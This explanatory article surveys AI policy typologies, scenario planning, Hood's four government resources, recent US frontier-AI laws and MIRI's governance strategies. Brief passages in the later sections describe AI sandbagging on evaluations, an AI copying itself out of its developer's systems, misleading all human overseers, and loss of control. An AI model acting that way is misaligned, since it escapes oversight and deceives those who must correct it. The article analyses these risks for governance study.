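# Typologies of AI policy and scenario mapping for the governance of superintelligence

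## Policy instruments, strategies and scenarios

AI policy is whatever governments, companies and alliances do to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. A typology of AI policy sorts those measures into kinds. A scenario map sets out several possible futures, so that people can compare how the measures would work in each before they know which one is coming. Both tools predate AI, and planners use them for many technologies. They matter more than usual for superintelligence because governments have to choose a policy before anyone can study a superintelligent system, and experts disagree about much of what the choice depends on.

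### What superintelligence means

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. The usual wording comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 definition covers any intellect that far outdoes human thinking in "virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each excels at only one task. It also distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), though people often confuse the two. AGI performs at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, while superintelligence outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all of them. This gap is wide, so a policy that suits AGI may not suit superintelligence.

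*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar before the US Congress, would outlaw systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, a threshold closer to AGI than to what Bostrom meant by superintelligence. The White House uses the term far more broadly. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set, including a spam filter. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (Wiley Rein, 2026), by a law firm, notes that the order doesn't change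 the reach of existing law, though Trump also asked his science adviser to propose a new statutory definition. California's governor has told state agencies to keep the old term. In a federal document, "Super Intelligence" can therefore be read as meaning AI of any kind.

Governments have begun to discuss superintelligence in the stricter sense because they fear losing control of it, even as they compete to lead in AI. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that concern about catastrophic risks to humanity put AI at the top of the agenda for the September 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reports that the two governments agreed there on a regular dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz also recalls Trump's view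 that beating China is what mainly matters in the AI race. The White House said both sides would use its new term, but the Chinese text quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) uses "AI" throughout. Public worry adds pressure at home. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Senator Sanders's ban bill has not moved since it reached a Senate committee in September, but Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that he plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers.

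### Instruments and strategies

A policy instrument is a single tool for changing behaviour, such as a licence, a subsidy, a reporting duty or a public agency. For example, a law might require AI developers to tell a regulator within a fixed number of days whenever something goes seriously wrong, such as a model breaking into a computer system without permission or helping someone attack a hospital. Its drafters must decide who reports, to whom, how quickly, and what happens to a company that fails to report. Deciding what counts as an incident is probably the hardest part. The American and Chinese governments announced their incident channel without defining an incident, and Berkowitz notes that nobody could tell which events would be serious enough to use it.

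A strategy is an overall plan for who builds advanced AI, how fast and under whose control. A reporting duty does not settle who should build it. One strategy is a single international project, in which governments would pool researchers and computing power in one jointly controlled laboratory and forbid anyone else to attempt the same work. No single law could bring this about, because the governments would need a treaty, a shared budget, inspectors, limits on the sale of advanced chips and, quite likely, a duty to report incidents.

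The ban bill is a real legislative example of the same relation. Its strategy is to stop anyone, anywhere, from building superintelligence. Sanders and Casar would pursue this through a prohibition, a pause on advanced AI until a regulator is operating, a new cabinet-level agency to monitor the most capable systems, prison terms of up to 20 years, and diplomacy backed by export controls. Nearly all of these instruments could also serve other strategies. A government that wanted to win a race to superintelligence would also want export controls, to slow its rivals, and might well want an agency to monitor the most capable systems. Two governments with opposite aims can therefore pass similar laws, and an observer who sees only a country's instruments can misread its strategy.

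### What makes a typology good

A typology divides policies into kinds by one or more stated principles. Many lists of policies have no such principle. For example, a ministry might sort its ideas into taxes, licences, international measures and safety measures. Taxes and licences are tools, "international" describes who takes part, and "safety" describes a purpose. A treaty that requires licences for dangerous models would belong in three of these categories, and a domestic grant for retraining workers would belong in none. In a good typology, the kinds do not overlap, and together they cover everything it is meant to sort.

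A typology of AI policies needs a clear principle, categories that don't overlap and a place for every policy, but it also has to be useful for some decision. Sorting policies by the first letter of their names would meet the first three requirements and help nobody. Different decisions call for different divisions. An official who must divide work among agencies wants to know which tool each policy uses, while an official with limited time wants to know which policies can wait.

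A literature review by Matthijs Maas, *Advanced AI Governance*, is a typology of research rather than of policy, and it gives a fair idea of how the tests work in practice. Maas divides the field by the job that each piece of work does:

- Problem-clarifying work asks what makes advanced AI hard to govern.
- Option-identifying work asks who could act, and what levers each of them holds.
- Prescriptive work argues for particular priorities and policies.

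The division follows a clear principle and is useful because it lets a reader see whether two researchers disagree about the facts, about what is possible or about what to do. Coverage is weaker, and Maas himself estimates that the review captures at best around 70 per cent of the work on many of its questions. Some of the lower-level categories also overlap. His summary of concrete proposals includes pauses on AI development, licensing regimes, international research hubs, bilateral agreements and multilateral agreements, so a pause agreed between two countries would fit under two headings. This does little harm in a guide to reading, but it would matter more in a list from which a government has to choose, because the same policy could appear as two separate options.

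### Scenarios, forecasts and deep uncertainty

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability attached, such as "There is a 30 per cent chance of AGI by 2030." A long enough record of such claims shows how good the forecaster is. A scenario is an internally consistent description of one possible future, offered without a claim that it will happen. It might begin, "Suppose AGI arrives in 2030 and two countries have it." Events cannot refute a scenario as they can count against a forecast, but a scenario can still be bad if its parts contradict each other or if it would not change any decision.

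Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, defines scenarios in terms of strategic parameters, which are uncertain features of the world that affect which policies make sense. A scenario assigns a value to each parameter and often includes a story. The economist Anton Korinek used a single parameter, the time until AGI, with three values: business as usual, about twenty years and about five years. The AI company Anthropic has used another, the difficulty of making AI safe, with optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic values. Combining the two parameters gives nine scenarios.

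Combinations matter because parameters interact. Twenty years to AGI would leave more time to prepare than five, but if safety turns out to be easy, a faster arrival might be preferable because people would enjoy the benefits sooner. Studying each parameter separately would miss this interaction. However, the number of combinations grows quickly. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law whose handful of parameters allowed 486 combinations. These were too many to think through one by one, so the study treated most of the parameters separately. Other researchers have found ways to shorten such a list, for example by using a computer to find clusters in what experts expect.

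With ordinary risk, people more or less forecast and plan for the likeliest future. An insurer cannot know which houses will burn this year, but it has records of many houses, and competitors with similar records will reach similar odds. It multiplies the cost of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results and sets a premium. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes, so this calculation has no agreed numbers to start from.

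The evidence that AI belongs in this second category is fairly strong. Convergence Analysis has an interest in the conclusion, but the findings it relies on come from other people:

- Grace and colleagues, who surveyed a large number of AI experts, found that the answers differed widely and shifted with the wording of the questions. They warned readers not to treat even the averages as an accurate guide.
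- In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus narrowly beat chance, according to one analysis. Another analysis, of different AI questions, was kinder to the site, but its authors agreed that questions about AI tend to be harder than most.
- The Forecasting Research Institute brought experts together with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of prediction, and rewarded them for persuading one another. After months of debate the experts still put the risk of human extinction from AI much higher than the superforecasters did.

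The last result is the most telling because ordinary disagreement tends to shrink when people exchange reasons, and here it did not. One explanation is that forecasters have no base rate to use. Insurers can estimate the risk of fire from past fires, but there is no known case of a civilisation going through the arrival of advanced AI. Some of the forecasts may still have been close to the truth, but governments have no accepted way of telling which.

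Disagreement about the list of outcomes is harder to measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) observes that people who face the same decision often disagree about how much anyone knows and what kind of knowledge it is, and therefore about which states of the world deserve attention. The same is true of scenario planners. Convergence Analysis concedes that there is no single correct set of parameters, so another team could draw up a different but equally reasonable set of futures.

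### Options by scenarios

A typology and a scenario map can be combined in one table, with policy options from the typology as rows and scenarios from the map as columns. An option may be an instrument or a whole strategy. Each cell holds a judgement of how the option would fare in that scenario. In Maas's terms, problem-clarifying work helps to draw up the columns, option-identifying work helps to draw up the rows, and prescriptive work recommends an option.

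The smallest useful version has two of each. The entries below are guesses, for illustration only.

| | The United States and China cooperate and inspect each other's AI laboratories | The two countries cut off contact and race |
|---|---|---|
| **A duty to report incidents** | Does well. Regulators hear of accidents early and can warn each other. | Does acceptably. Regulators still learn from accidents at home, but secrecy stops the warnings at the border. |
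| **A single international project** | Could do very well. One closely guarded laboratory takes the place of a race. | Fails. Without both countries, the project is one more competitor. |

The reporting duty is a robust option, meaning it does acceptably well in most or all of the scenarios considered. The international project is a contingent option, worth adopting only in some of them. In the cooperative scenario, the project might achieve far more than any reporting duty could, but a government that looked only for robust options would never choose it. The two options are compatible, since a joint laboratory could itself be under a duty to report.

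Filling in a cell requires a standard of success, and Convergence Analysis suggests two. A planner can ask whether the option blocks a "threat model", a described path to existential catastrophe, or whether it advances a "theory of victory", a described path to avoiding one. Convergence Analysis leans towards theories of victory because it considers a strategy easier to design for one outcome than against many, though researchers have published less about them. Both standards omit some effects of a policy, which could lower the danger from AI and still do great harm, for instance by delaying technology that would have protected people from some other catastrophe.

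Whether something belongs in a row or a column also depends on who is choosing. Cooperation between China and the United States is a column for a small country, which cannot control it. For the two presidents it is at least partly a row, because they can decide to cooperate. Convergence Analysis notes more generally that one actor may be able to change what another must treat as fixed. A table that is useful to a president may therefore be nearly useless to a Danish minister, even if every cell is correct.

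The table does not remove the need for probabilities. If everyone agreed on how likely each scenario was, they could weight the cells accordingly and reduce each strategy's row to a single score. Without that agreement, a strategy that does well in every scenario is still an easy choice, but Convergence Analysis expects most strategies to work in some scenarios and fail in others. Someone then has to forecast which scenarios are likelier, though this forecast can be narrower. For example, a government weighing the international project needs to know whether its rivals would join, but not the exact year AGI will arrive.

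## Hood's four government resources applied to AI policy

A government can compare only the policies that somebody has thought of, and its list of options usually comes from whatever people are proposing that year. Christopher Hood, a British scholar of public administration, suggested a more stable starting point. In *The Tools of Government* (1983), he sorted policy instruments by which of four resources a government uses when it acts.

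### The four resources

The scheme goes by the nickname NATO, from the initials of nodality, authority, treasure and organisation. Margetts (2015), who wrote a 2007 update of the book with Hood, defined the four in a talk at a British army garrison:

- Nodality is a central position in social and information networks. A government uses it when it publishes a warning about a dangerous AI model and people take notice.
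- Authority is the power to demand, forbid, guarantee or adjudicate. A government uses it to ban a model, or to certify one as safe.
- Treasure is money, or anything else that can change hands as freely as money. A grant for safety research is an example.
- Organisation is the people, land, buildings, equipment and computers that a government has at its disposal, such as a state laboratory that builds its own models.

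Page and McLean (2025), in *Christopher Hood*, a memoir for the British Academy, explain that a government can use each resource as an "effector", to change what happens outside government, or as a "detector", to learn what is going on there. The examples above are all effectors. To detect, a ministry can listen to what people tell it unprompted (nodality), compel a company to report (authority), pay for information (treasure) or send its own staff to look (organisation). Officials can't regulate an AI system they don't know about, and detection is probably the harder task with advanced AI because the most capable systems are inside a few companies.

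Hood wanted categories that would not go out of date. *Intellectual obsolescence and intellectual makeovers* (Hood, 2007) argues that changing technology makes it more necessary to compare policies in terms that don't mention technology. This argument applies fairly well to AI. A category such as "rules for chatbots" would have seemed sensible in 2023 and too narrow by 2026, but governments still have to choose among informing people, ordering them, paying them and doing the work themselves.

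Hood was less sure that the scheme was useful. It classifies policies but does not explain them, and he asked whether collecting tools was any better than "collecting stamps". As Page and McLean report it, he answered only that the scheme might help people make sense of a complicated subject and might get policymakers to think a bit more about what they were doing.

### Sixteen kinds of AI policy

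*Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) applies Hood's resources to AI at the end of a procedure for helping policymakers decide what to do about a particular AI system. Policymakers and a few representatives of other groups first settle the mandate, participants and rules. A much wider group then debates how the system would affect people's capabilities and opportunities, using the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as a starting list of topics. This group includes people affected by the system, its developers, experts independent of the developers, and interpreters who can explain the technical parts. They record judgements rather than scores, ranging from "clearly constrains" to "clearly enables", with the arguments for each. The first group then applies a decision rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, and publishes the result and any dissent.

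Fourie wants this to complement the usual risk assessments, which he thinks cover too little of what society might gain from AI. Once the group has reached its view of the system, policymakers need a range of possible responses. Fourie sets these out in a grid of Hood's four resources against four levels of intervention. Two policies that he considers hybrids appear in two cells each and are marked with an asterisk.

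| | Nodality | Authority | Treasure | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Enabling** | Ethical charters, guides to good practice, awareness campaigns | National AI strategies, templates for voluntary impact assessments | Pilot grants, prizes, seed funding | Temporary taskforces, advisory boards |
| **Steering** | Voluntary transparency registries, public scorecards | Technical standards for self-regulation or co-regulation, certification with light enforcement | Tax credits, subsidies for compliance tools | Semi-independent oversight bodies, observatories of AI use |
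| **Compulsory** | Mandatory impact assessments* | Laws against harmful uses, mandatory impact assessments* | Grants conditional on compliance, differentiated taxes | Permanent regulators, dedicated inspectorates |
| **Command** | State-run dashboards of reported risks, mandatory disclosure portals | Constitutional or treaty commitments, procurement rules* | Procurement rules*, large shifts in public spending | State-owned AI infrastructure, critical AI systems built in-house |

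The treasure column shows the idea most clearly. A government can give small grants, reward companies that buy compliance tools, refuse money to those that break the rules, or redirect a large part of its budget. But Fourie does not define the levels, and "compulsory" is hard to distinguish from "command". A mandatory disclosure portal seems no more forceful than a mandatory impact assessment. Most of the bottom row consists of things the state does itself or promises to do, so the levels seem to mix how hard the government pushes others with how much of the work it takes on.

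Some of the columns are debatable too. Fourie treats a national AI strategy as a soft form of authority, but such a strategy usually demands and forbids nothing, which makes it an exercise of nodality by Margetts's definition. He also marks fewer hybrids than he could have. Differentiated taxes involve money but depend on law to make people pay them, and an inspectorate can do little beyond reading public statements if it has no legal right of entry. Almost any serious policy draws on more than one resource, so it is often more useful to ask which resource the policy would fail without.

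The table is also only loosely connected to the deliberation before it. A group might conclude that an AI tutor clearly expands education and somewhat constrains teachers' work, but Fourie gives no rule for deciding whether that calls for a subsidy, a standard or a ban. With sixteen cells, the table is at least manageable. Margetts, a former student of Hood's, recalled that the matrices he drew on whiteboards would become too complicated well before he stopped to ask whether they had.

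### Three state laws and a voluntary accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is a useful real-world test of the table. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, or face fines of up to $1 million for each violation. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. If the incident puts lives in imminent danger, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. SB 53 also protects employees who raise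 concerns about catastrophic risk and, if the legislature provides funding, sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same revenue threshold and also requires safety frameworks, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The trade publication The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that registration has opened and that fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, a broadly similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it requires large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent audit. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier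 AI* (2026), identifies this as the first such requirement in any state.

The federal government has relied on promises from AI companies rather than law. On 29 September 2026, a year to the day after California's governor signed SB 53, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his term for AI of any kind. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia as the signatories. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the companies agreed to four layers of protection, namely controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, classes the arrangement as self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating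 ambition*, sums up its terms as an invitation to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The arrangement does set some deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

None of the state laws fits in a single cell, and it makes more sense to sort them provision by provision.

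| Provision | Level | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: publish a safety framework and follow it | Compulsory | Authority and nodality |
| SB 53: report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services | Compulsory | Authority to compel the reports, organisation to read them |
| SB 53: plan a public computing cluster | Command | Organisation and treasure |
| RAISE Act: register with a new state office | Compulsory | Authority and organisation |
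| SB 315: undergo an independent audit every year | Compulsory | Authority, plus the staff of private auditors |
| Accord: hire outside auditors and involve the board | Steering | Nodality, with authority in the background |

Only California uses all four resources in one statute, SB 53, though its use of treasure depends on a future budget. The statute is more than regulation because it also includes CalCompute, which has little to do with policing companies.

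The Accord is hard to classify. It fits in Fourie's table under authority at the steering level, next to standards for self-regulation, but it hardly counts as authority by Hood's definition, because the president didn't order anyone to do anything. He used his position at the centre of attention to get six companies to make a public promise. There may also be an implied threat, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to turn the commitments into binding regulation. If the companies signed mainly to avoid a law, then authority was a large part of why they signed, even though it doesn't appear in the text.

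SB 315 and the Accord also show why the resource matters as well as the duty. Both call for independent audits. The Accord should produce them about a year sooner, but a company could back out of it without being fined, whereas Illinois can compel audits from unwilling companies under SB 315. Sorting policies by topic would put both under "audits" and hide this difference.

### Other ways to divide the same policies

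Hood observed in 2007 that the main schools of research on policy instruments disagree less than they seem to, because they ask different questions. The principles that people use to sort AI policy also conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions.

*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) takes the simplest division from research on innovation policy. It has three parts: regulatory instruments set rules and standards, economic instruments change what things cost, and soft instruments work through information and voluntary action. In an older version, which Fourie also discusses, the three are sticks, carrots and sermons. Either version is easier to remember than Hood's, and most of the measures above are easy to classify with it. The state laws are mainly regulatory and the Accord is soft. However, both versions blur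 or lose organisation, the resource a government uses when it does the work itself. This loss is small for most technologies but large for superintelligence, because a national laboratory or a joint international project would be among the most consequential things a government could choose, and neither is really a rule, an incentive or a piece of advice.

Azin and Zandhessami use such categories to compare the goals of national AI strategies with the instruments meant to achieve them. Countries that wanted to compete economically tended to fund innovation well, while ethical goals often lacked matching regulation. The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin, as the paper describes its sample only as "15-20" strategies.

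A second approach asks which part of AI production a policy acts on. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, distinguish four targets: data, compute (the chips and data centres that do the calculations), models and algorithms, and deployment. They cross these with six capacities that governance needs:

- assessing systems,
- gaining access to them,
- verifying claims about them,
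- securing them,
- turning general principles into technical requirements,
- monitoring the wider AI industry.

The cells contain unsolved technical problems, not policies, and the last two capacities apply to all the targets. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the capacities overlap and leave things out, so the scheme would fail a strict test for a typology.

It is still useful here because it shows whether a legal duty is technically possible. Illinois can require an audit, but for the audit to be useful, outsiders need good access to the model and reliable ways to evaluate it. Reuel and colleagues list both as open problems. They describe the same gap in watermarking, where policymakers embraced hidden signals that mark text or images as AI-made before anyone had shown that current methods would do what they wanted. Hood's scheme does not show whether the watermarks a law requires would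 work.

Sorting by target also shows where the measures cluster. SB 53 uses compute to decide whom it covers, but most of its duties concern models and their deployment. The exception is CalCompute, which matches a cell that Reuel and colleagues label as the provision of compute resources. Almost nothing in the three laws acts on the supply of chips, although chips may be easier to find and count than anything else in the list. A state legislature can do little about the chip trade, so this gap reflects the limits of state power more than the likely effectiveness of regulating chips.

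Neither approach considers who made the decision, but the political scientist Han does. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains that Han sorts AI governance into four categories by whether it arises from a democratic process and whether it binds anyone. The state laws are democratic and binding. The Accord isn't binding, and whether it is democratic is debatable, because an elected president took part but Congress did not vote on it. If the White House turned the same four layers into binding rules without Congress, the change would be a move from nodality to authority in Hood's typology and, in Han's, a move towards binding power without a democratic process, the category Han finds most worrying.

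These principles supplement Hood's rather than replace it. An official drafting a bill might use Hood's to look for missing tools, the list of targets to check that the tools can work, and Han's axes to check whether anyone has agreed to them.

### Hard cases

If an AI company voluntarily pauses the training of its next model, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did for a time in 2026, the pause has no cell in Hood's scheme because it involves no government resource. This is a serious gap, since a decision inside one company could matter more than most laws. The scheme could be applied to companies as well, since they too have information, money, staff and a kind of authority over their employees. But "authority" would then cover both a manager's instruction and a criminal statute, which most people would want to keep separate.

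The law can sometimes enforce a private promise. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own published framework risks a fine, so a commitment in that framework to pause when a model reaches some dangerous ability has a little state authority behind it. The company can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. A pause can therefore move from outside the table to partly inside it without any change in what the company intends to do.

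A treaty is better understood as a package of instruments than as a single instrument. Fourie classifies treaty commitments as authority at the level of command, but that is right only for what happens inside each country once a treaty is agreed, because no one has command over the countries themselves. A treaty to limit the training of very large models would rest on consent, and it would need inspectors (organisation), information exchange (nodality) and perhaps payments to reluctant states (treasure) before anyone could rely on it. It would also depend on methods for verifying what a data centre is computing, which Reuel and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

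Hood's scheme is hardest to apply to a state that depends on the companies it regulates, because it assumes that the government has all four resources and only has to choose among them. Margetts noted in 2015 that this was no longer true of nodality. Governments were once at the centre of information networks simply because they were governments, but new gaps had opened between what they knew and what others knew. *How rediscovering nodality can improve democratic governance in a digital world* (2024) agrees that citizens who are well connected online can challenge the government's position, but argues that they can also strengthen it. The organisation resource has weakened as well. *The political economy of digital government* (Margetts and Dunleavy, 2024) argues that Silicon Valley firms drove governments' own turn to data science and AI, which leaves officials relying on outside suppliers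 for some of the skills they would need to check those suppliers' work.

The Accord has the same weakness, because the companies will hire the auditors, and much of what the government learns about the most advanced models will come through people the developers chose. Fourie warns of what Papyshev and Yarime call "regulatory gifting", in which well-meaning officials reshape regulation to suit the companies it is meant to restrain. He thinks the danger is greatest where the rules are non-binding principles. This hasn't necessarily happened with the Accord, since outside audits are more than most companies had accepted before. But a table entry under "nodality" or "authority" doesn't show how much of that resource the government has.

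### State power and superintelligence

Hood knew that tools work only under certain conditions. His earlier book, *The Limits of Administration* (1976), described what "perfect administration" would require, including clear objectives, unambiguous instructions, a perfect flow of information, complete obedience and unlimited time and money. No government has met these conditions, and Hood used the list to diagnose failures. It is useful here too because superintelligence would strain several of the conditions at once. Events might move faster than a ministry could react, officials might not understand the reports they received, and the system itself might not follow instructions.

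Rost argues that most theories of governance assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal understanding. He tests this assumption on an imagined superintelligence with limited authority over people, using six standards that include accountability, people's ability to correct or shut down the institution, and freedom from arbitrary power. Four of the six fail. He expects better institutional design to repair two of the failures, but believes the other two need new political theory. He also finds that normally independent checks begin to fail together because each depends on the same human capacity for oversight.

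Rost's case is an AI that governs, while Hood's scheme is about governments that regulate, so the argument doesn't automatically transfer, though its point about joint failure seems to. In ordinary policy, the four detectors back each other up, since a government that can't get good information by law might buy it or send inspectors. If an AI system could mislead any human who examined it, four resources would give little more protection than one, because the company's report, the paid informant and the state inspector could all be wrong in the same way, and the public warning that relied on them would then be wrong too.

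How damaging this is depends on timing. Before superintelligence exists, the targets of policy are people, companies, chip factories and data centres, all of which states can already inspect, tax, fund or close. Many proposed policies would have to work before that point, so Hood's assumption is reasonable for much of the subject. Afterwards it could fail in two ways. A government that lost control of superintelligence might find all four of its resources nearly worthless. One that controlled such a system could have more nodality and organisation than any state in history, and its citizens would then have to worry about how powerful its tools were.

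The typology could still be useful as a checklist, which is roughly what Hood claimed for it. Applying the four resources as detectors to the measures of 2025 and 2026 shows a gap in the use of treasure. The states use authority to make companies report, and they have begun to build offices that can read the reports. California protects employees who speak up but doesn't pay them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has long paid people whose information leads to large penalties for financial misconduct, and a similar reward for evidence of hidden dangers in AI development would fill this gap. It might be a bad idea, because rewards can attract false reports and well-paid engineers may not respond to them. But a legislature that began with existing bills could easily have overlooked the option.

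## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's four strategies and rival lists

Hood's resources classify a government's tools, but not the strategies those tools serve. Several groups have tried to list the possible strategies. Their lists overlap heavily, partly because each group made up its own names.

The most detailed list comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that moved from technical safety research towards policy in 2023. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four strategies and judge each by four dangers:

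- Loss of control: AI disempowers humanity in pursuit of its own goals, probably killing everyone.
- Misuse: malicious or careless people use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon.
- War: great powers fight over AI.
- Lock-in: the world gets stuck with something terrible, such as a stable global dictatorship.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think loss of control is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. They support one of the four strategies and call the other three reckless, so their work is as much an argument as a typology.

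### An off switch and a halt

Barnett and Scher use "off switch" to mean the means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. Governments would need to know where the advanced chips are and what they are computing, and a legitimate body, such as the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, would need the power to order a shutdown. Countries could build the off switch without committing to ever use it, so Barnett and Scher hope to win over people who doubt that AI will escape control but worry about terrorists or unstable rivals.

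A halt is a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced AI. It might start with an emergency that governments would first have to contain, such as an AI system copying itself out of its developer's computers. A pause of months or years would follow while governments negotiated and set up inspections. The moratorium would come next, possibly lasting decades, and researchers could use the time to learn how to shape the goals of AI systems. Narrow AI, such as AI for medicine, could continue.

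This strategy depends on three demanding conditions. Dangerous training must continue to require large numbers of chips, because inspectors can find those. Capable models must not spread so widely that nobody can switch them off. Above all, leaders must agree that the danger is real, which Barnett and Scher regard as the hardest condition to meet. They accept that a government could abuse an off switch and that a halt would delay AI's benefits. They also call the strategy incomplete, since it leaves open how anyone would eventually build superintelligence.

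### The strategies that MIRI rejects

In the US national project, the American government takes over or closely directs AI development and races to superintelligence. The idea draws on writing by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The project would probably automate AI research first, so that each generation of AI could more quickly build a better one. If the resulting superintelligence obeyed its makers, the United States could use it to shut down rival projects and set the rules for everyone else.

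For this to work, the United States would have to keep a large lead, avoid sabotage and war, stop thieves from spreading the technology, control the AI while it improved itself, and turn technical superiority into stable power. If each of these had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of all five succeeding would be about one third. Barnett and Scher think the chance of controlling the AI is far lower than 80 per cent. They also doubt that the government could measure its own lead, because evaluations are unreliable and a model might deliberately underperform.

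Light-touch regulation leaves the main decisions to AI companies. MIRI's *Summary* considered this a fair description of the world in April 2026, and September's voluntary White House Accord hasn't changed it much. The strategy brings economic benefits quickly and alarms other countries less than a national project would. It would be safe only if companies protected their models from foreign spies and defensive technology kept up with whatever people did with openly released models. Barnett and Scher expect neither. Biological weapons, for example, seem much easier to make than to defend against. They also doubt that any government would stay out once private companies had systems that mattered to its military.

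In the last strategy, the threat of sabotage, each great power threatens to wreck any rival project that gets too far ahead. Development slows because nobody wants to lose an expensive project. Each power must be able to see what its rivals are doing and disrupt their projects before they gain a decisive advantage. Projects must therefore be secure enough to keep terrorists out but not so secure that rival governments can't get in. Sabotage could also lead to war, and countries that had given up on military dominance might still build dangerous systems for profit.

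Barnett and Scher summarise their judgements in a table of ratings:

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Off switch and halt** | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| **US national project** | High | Low | High | High |
| **Light touch** | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| **Threat of sabotage** | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The comparison seems a little unfair to the national project. The halt gets low risk ratings on the assumption that it works, and its difficulty is listed separately as a drawback. The risk of losing control would not be low if half the world ignored the halt, nor would the risk of war if two powers enforced it by bombing a third. Rated on the same assumption, the national project would also be low for loss of control, since a project that worked would by definition keep control of its AI.

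The conclusion that only the halt is acceptable also depends on how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. Convergence Analysis has scored three strategies against that uncertainty. If making superintelligence safe were fairly easy, the first column would matter much less. The national project would still look bad because of war and lock-in, but light touch would no longer be obviously worse than a halt that might fail.

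### A draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, turns MIRI's halt into a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead it and be the first members of its executive council. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that somebody else might catch up in a couple of years if both countries paused without global enforcement.

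The main rule concerns the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The treaty's upper limit on training compute is a hundredth of the threshold at which California's SB 53 applies. Two openly available models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, each took four or five times as much compute to train as the treaty would permit. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they consider stopping too late far worse than stopping too early.

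To enforce the limits, governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, spies and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. By a rough calculation, 16 of these chips running at half their rated speed would take a week or two to reach 10²² operations and two to four years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore do training that is supposed to need approval, but would need years for a prohibited run.

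Limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After five years it would have fallen by a factor of 3⁵, or 243, so a run at the legal limit would achieve what had taken about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations at the start. Eventually home computers would be dangerous, and few people would want a treaty that monitors them. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold.

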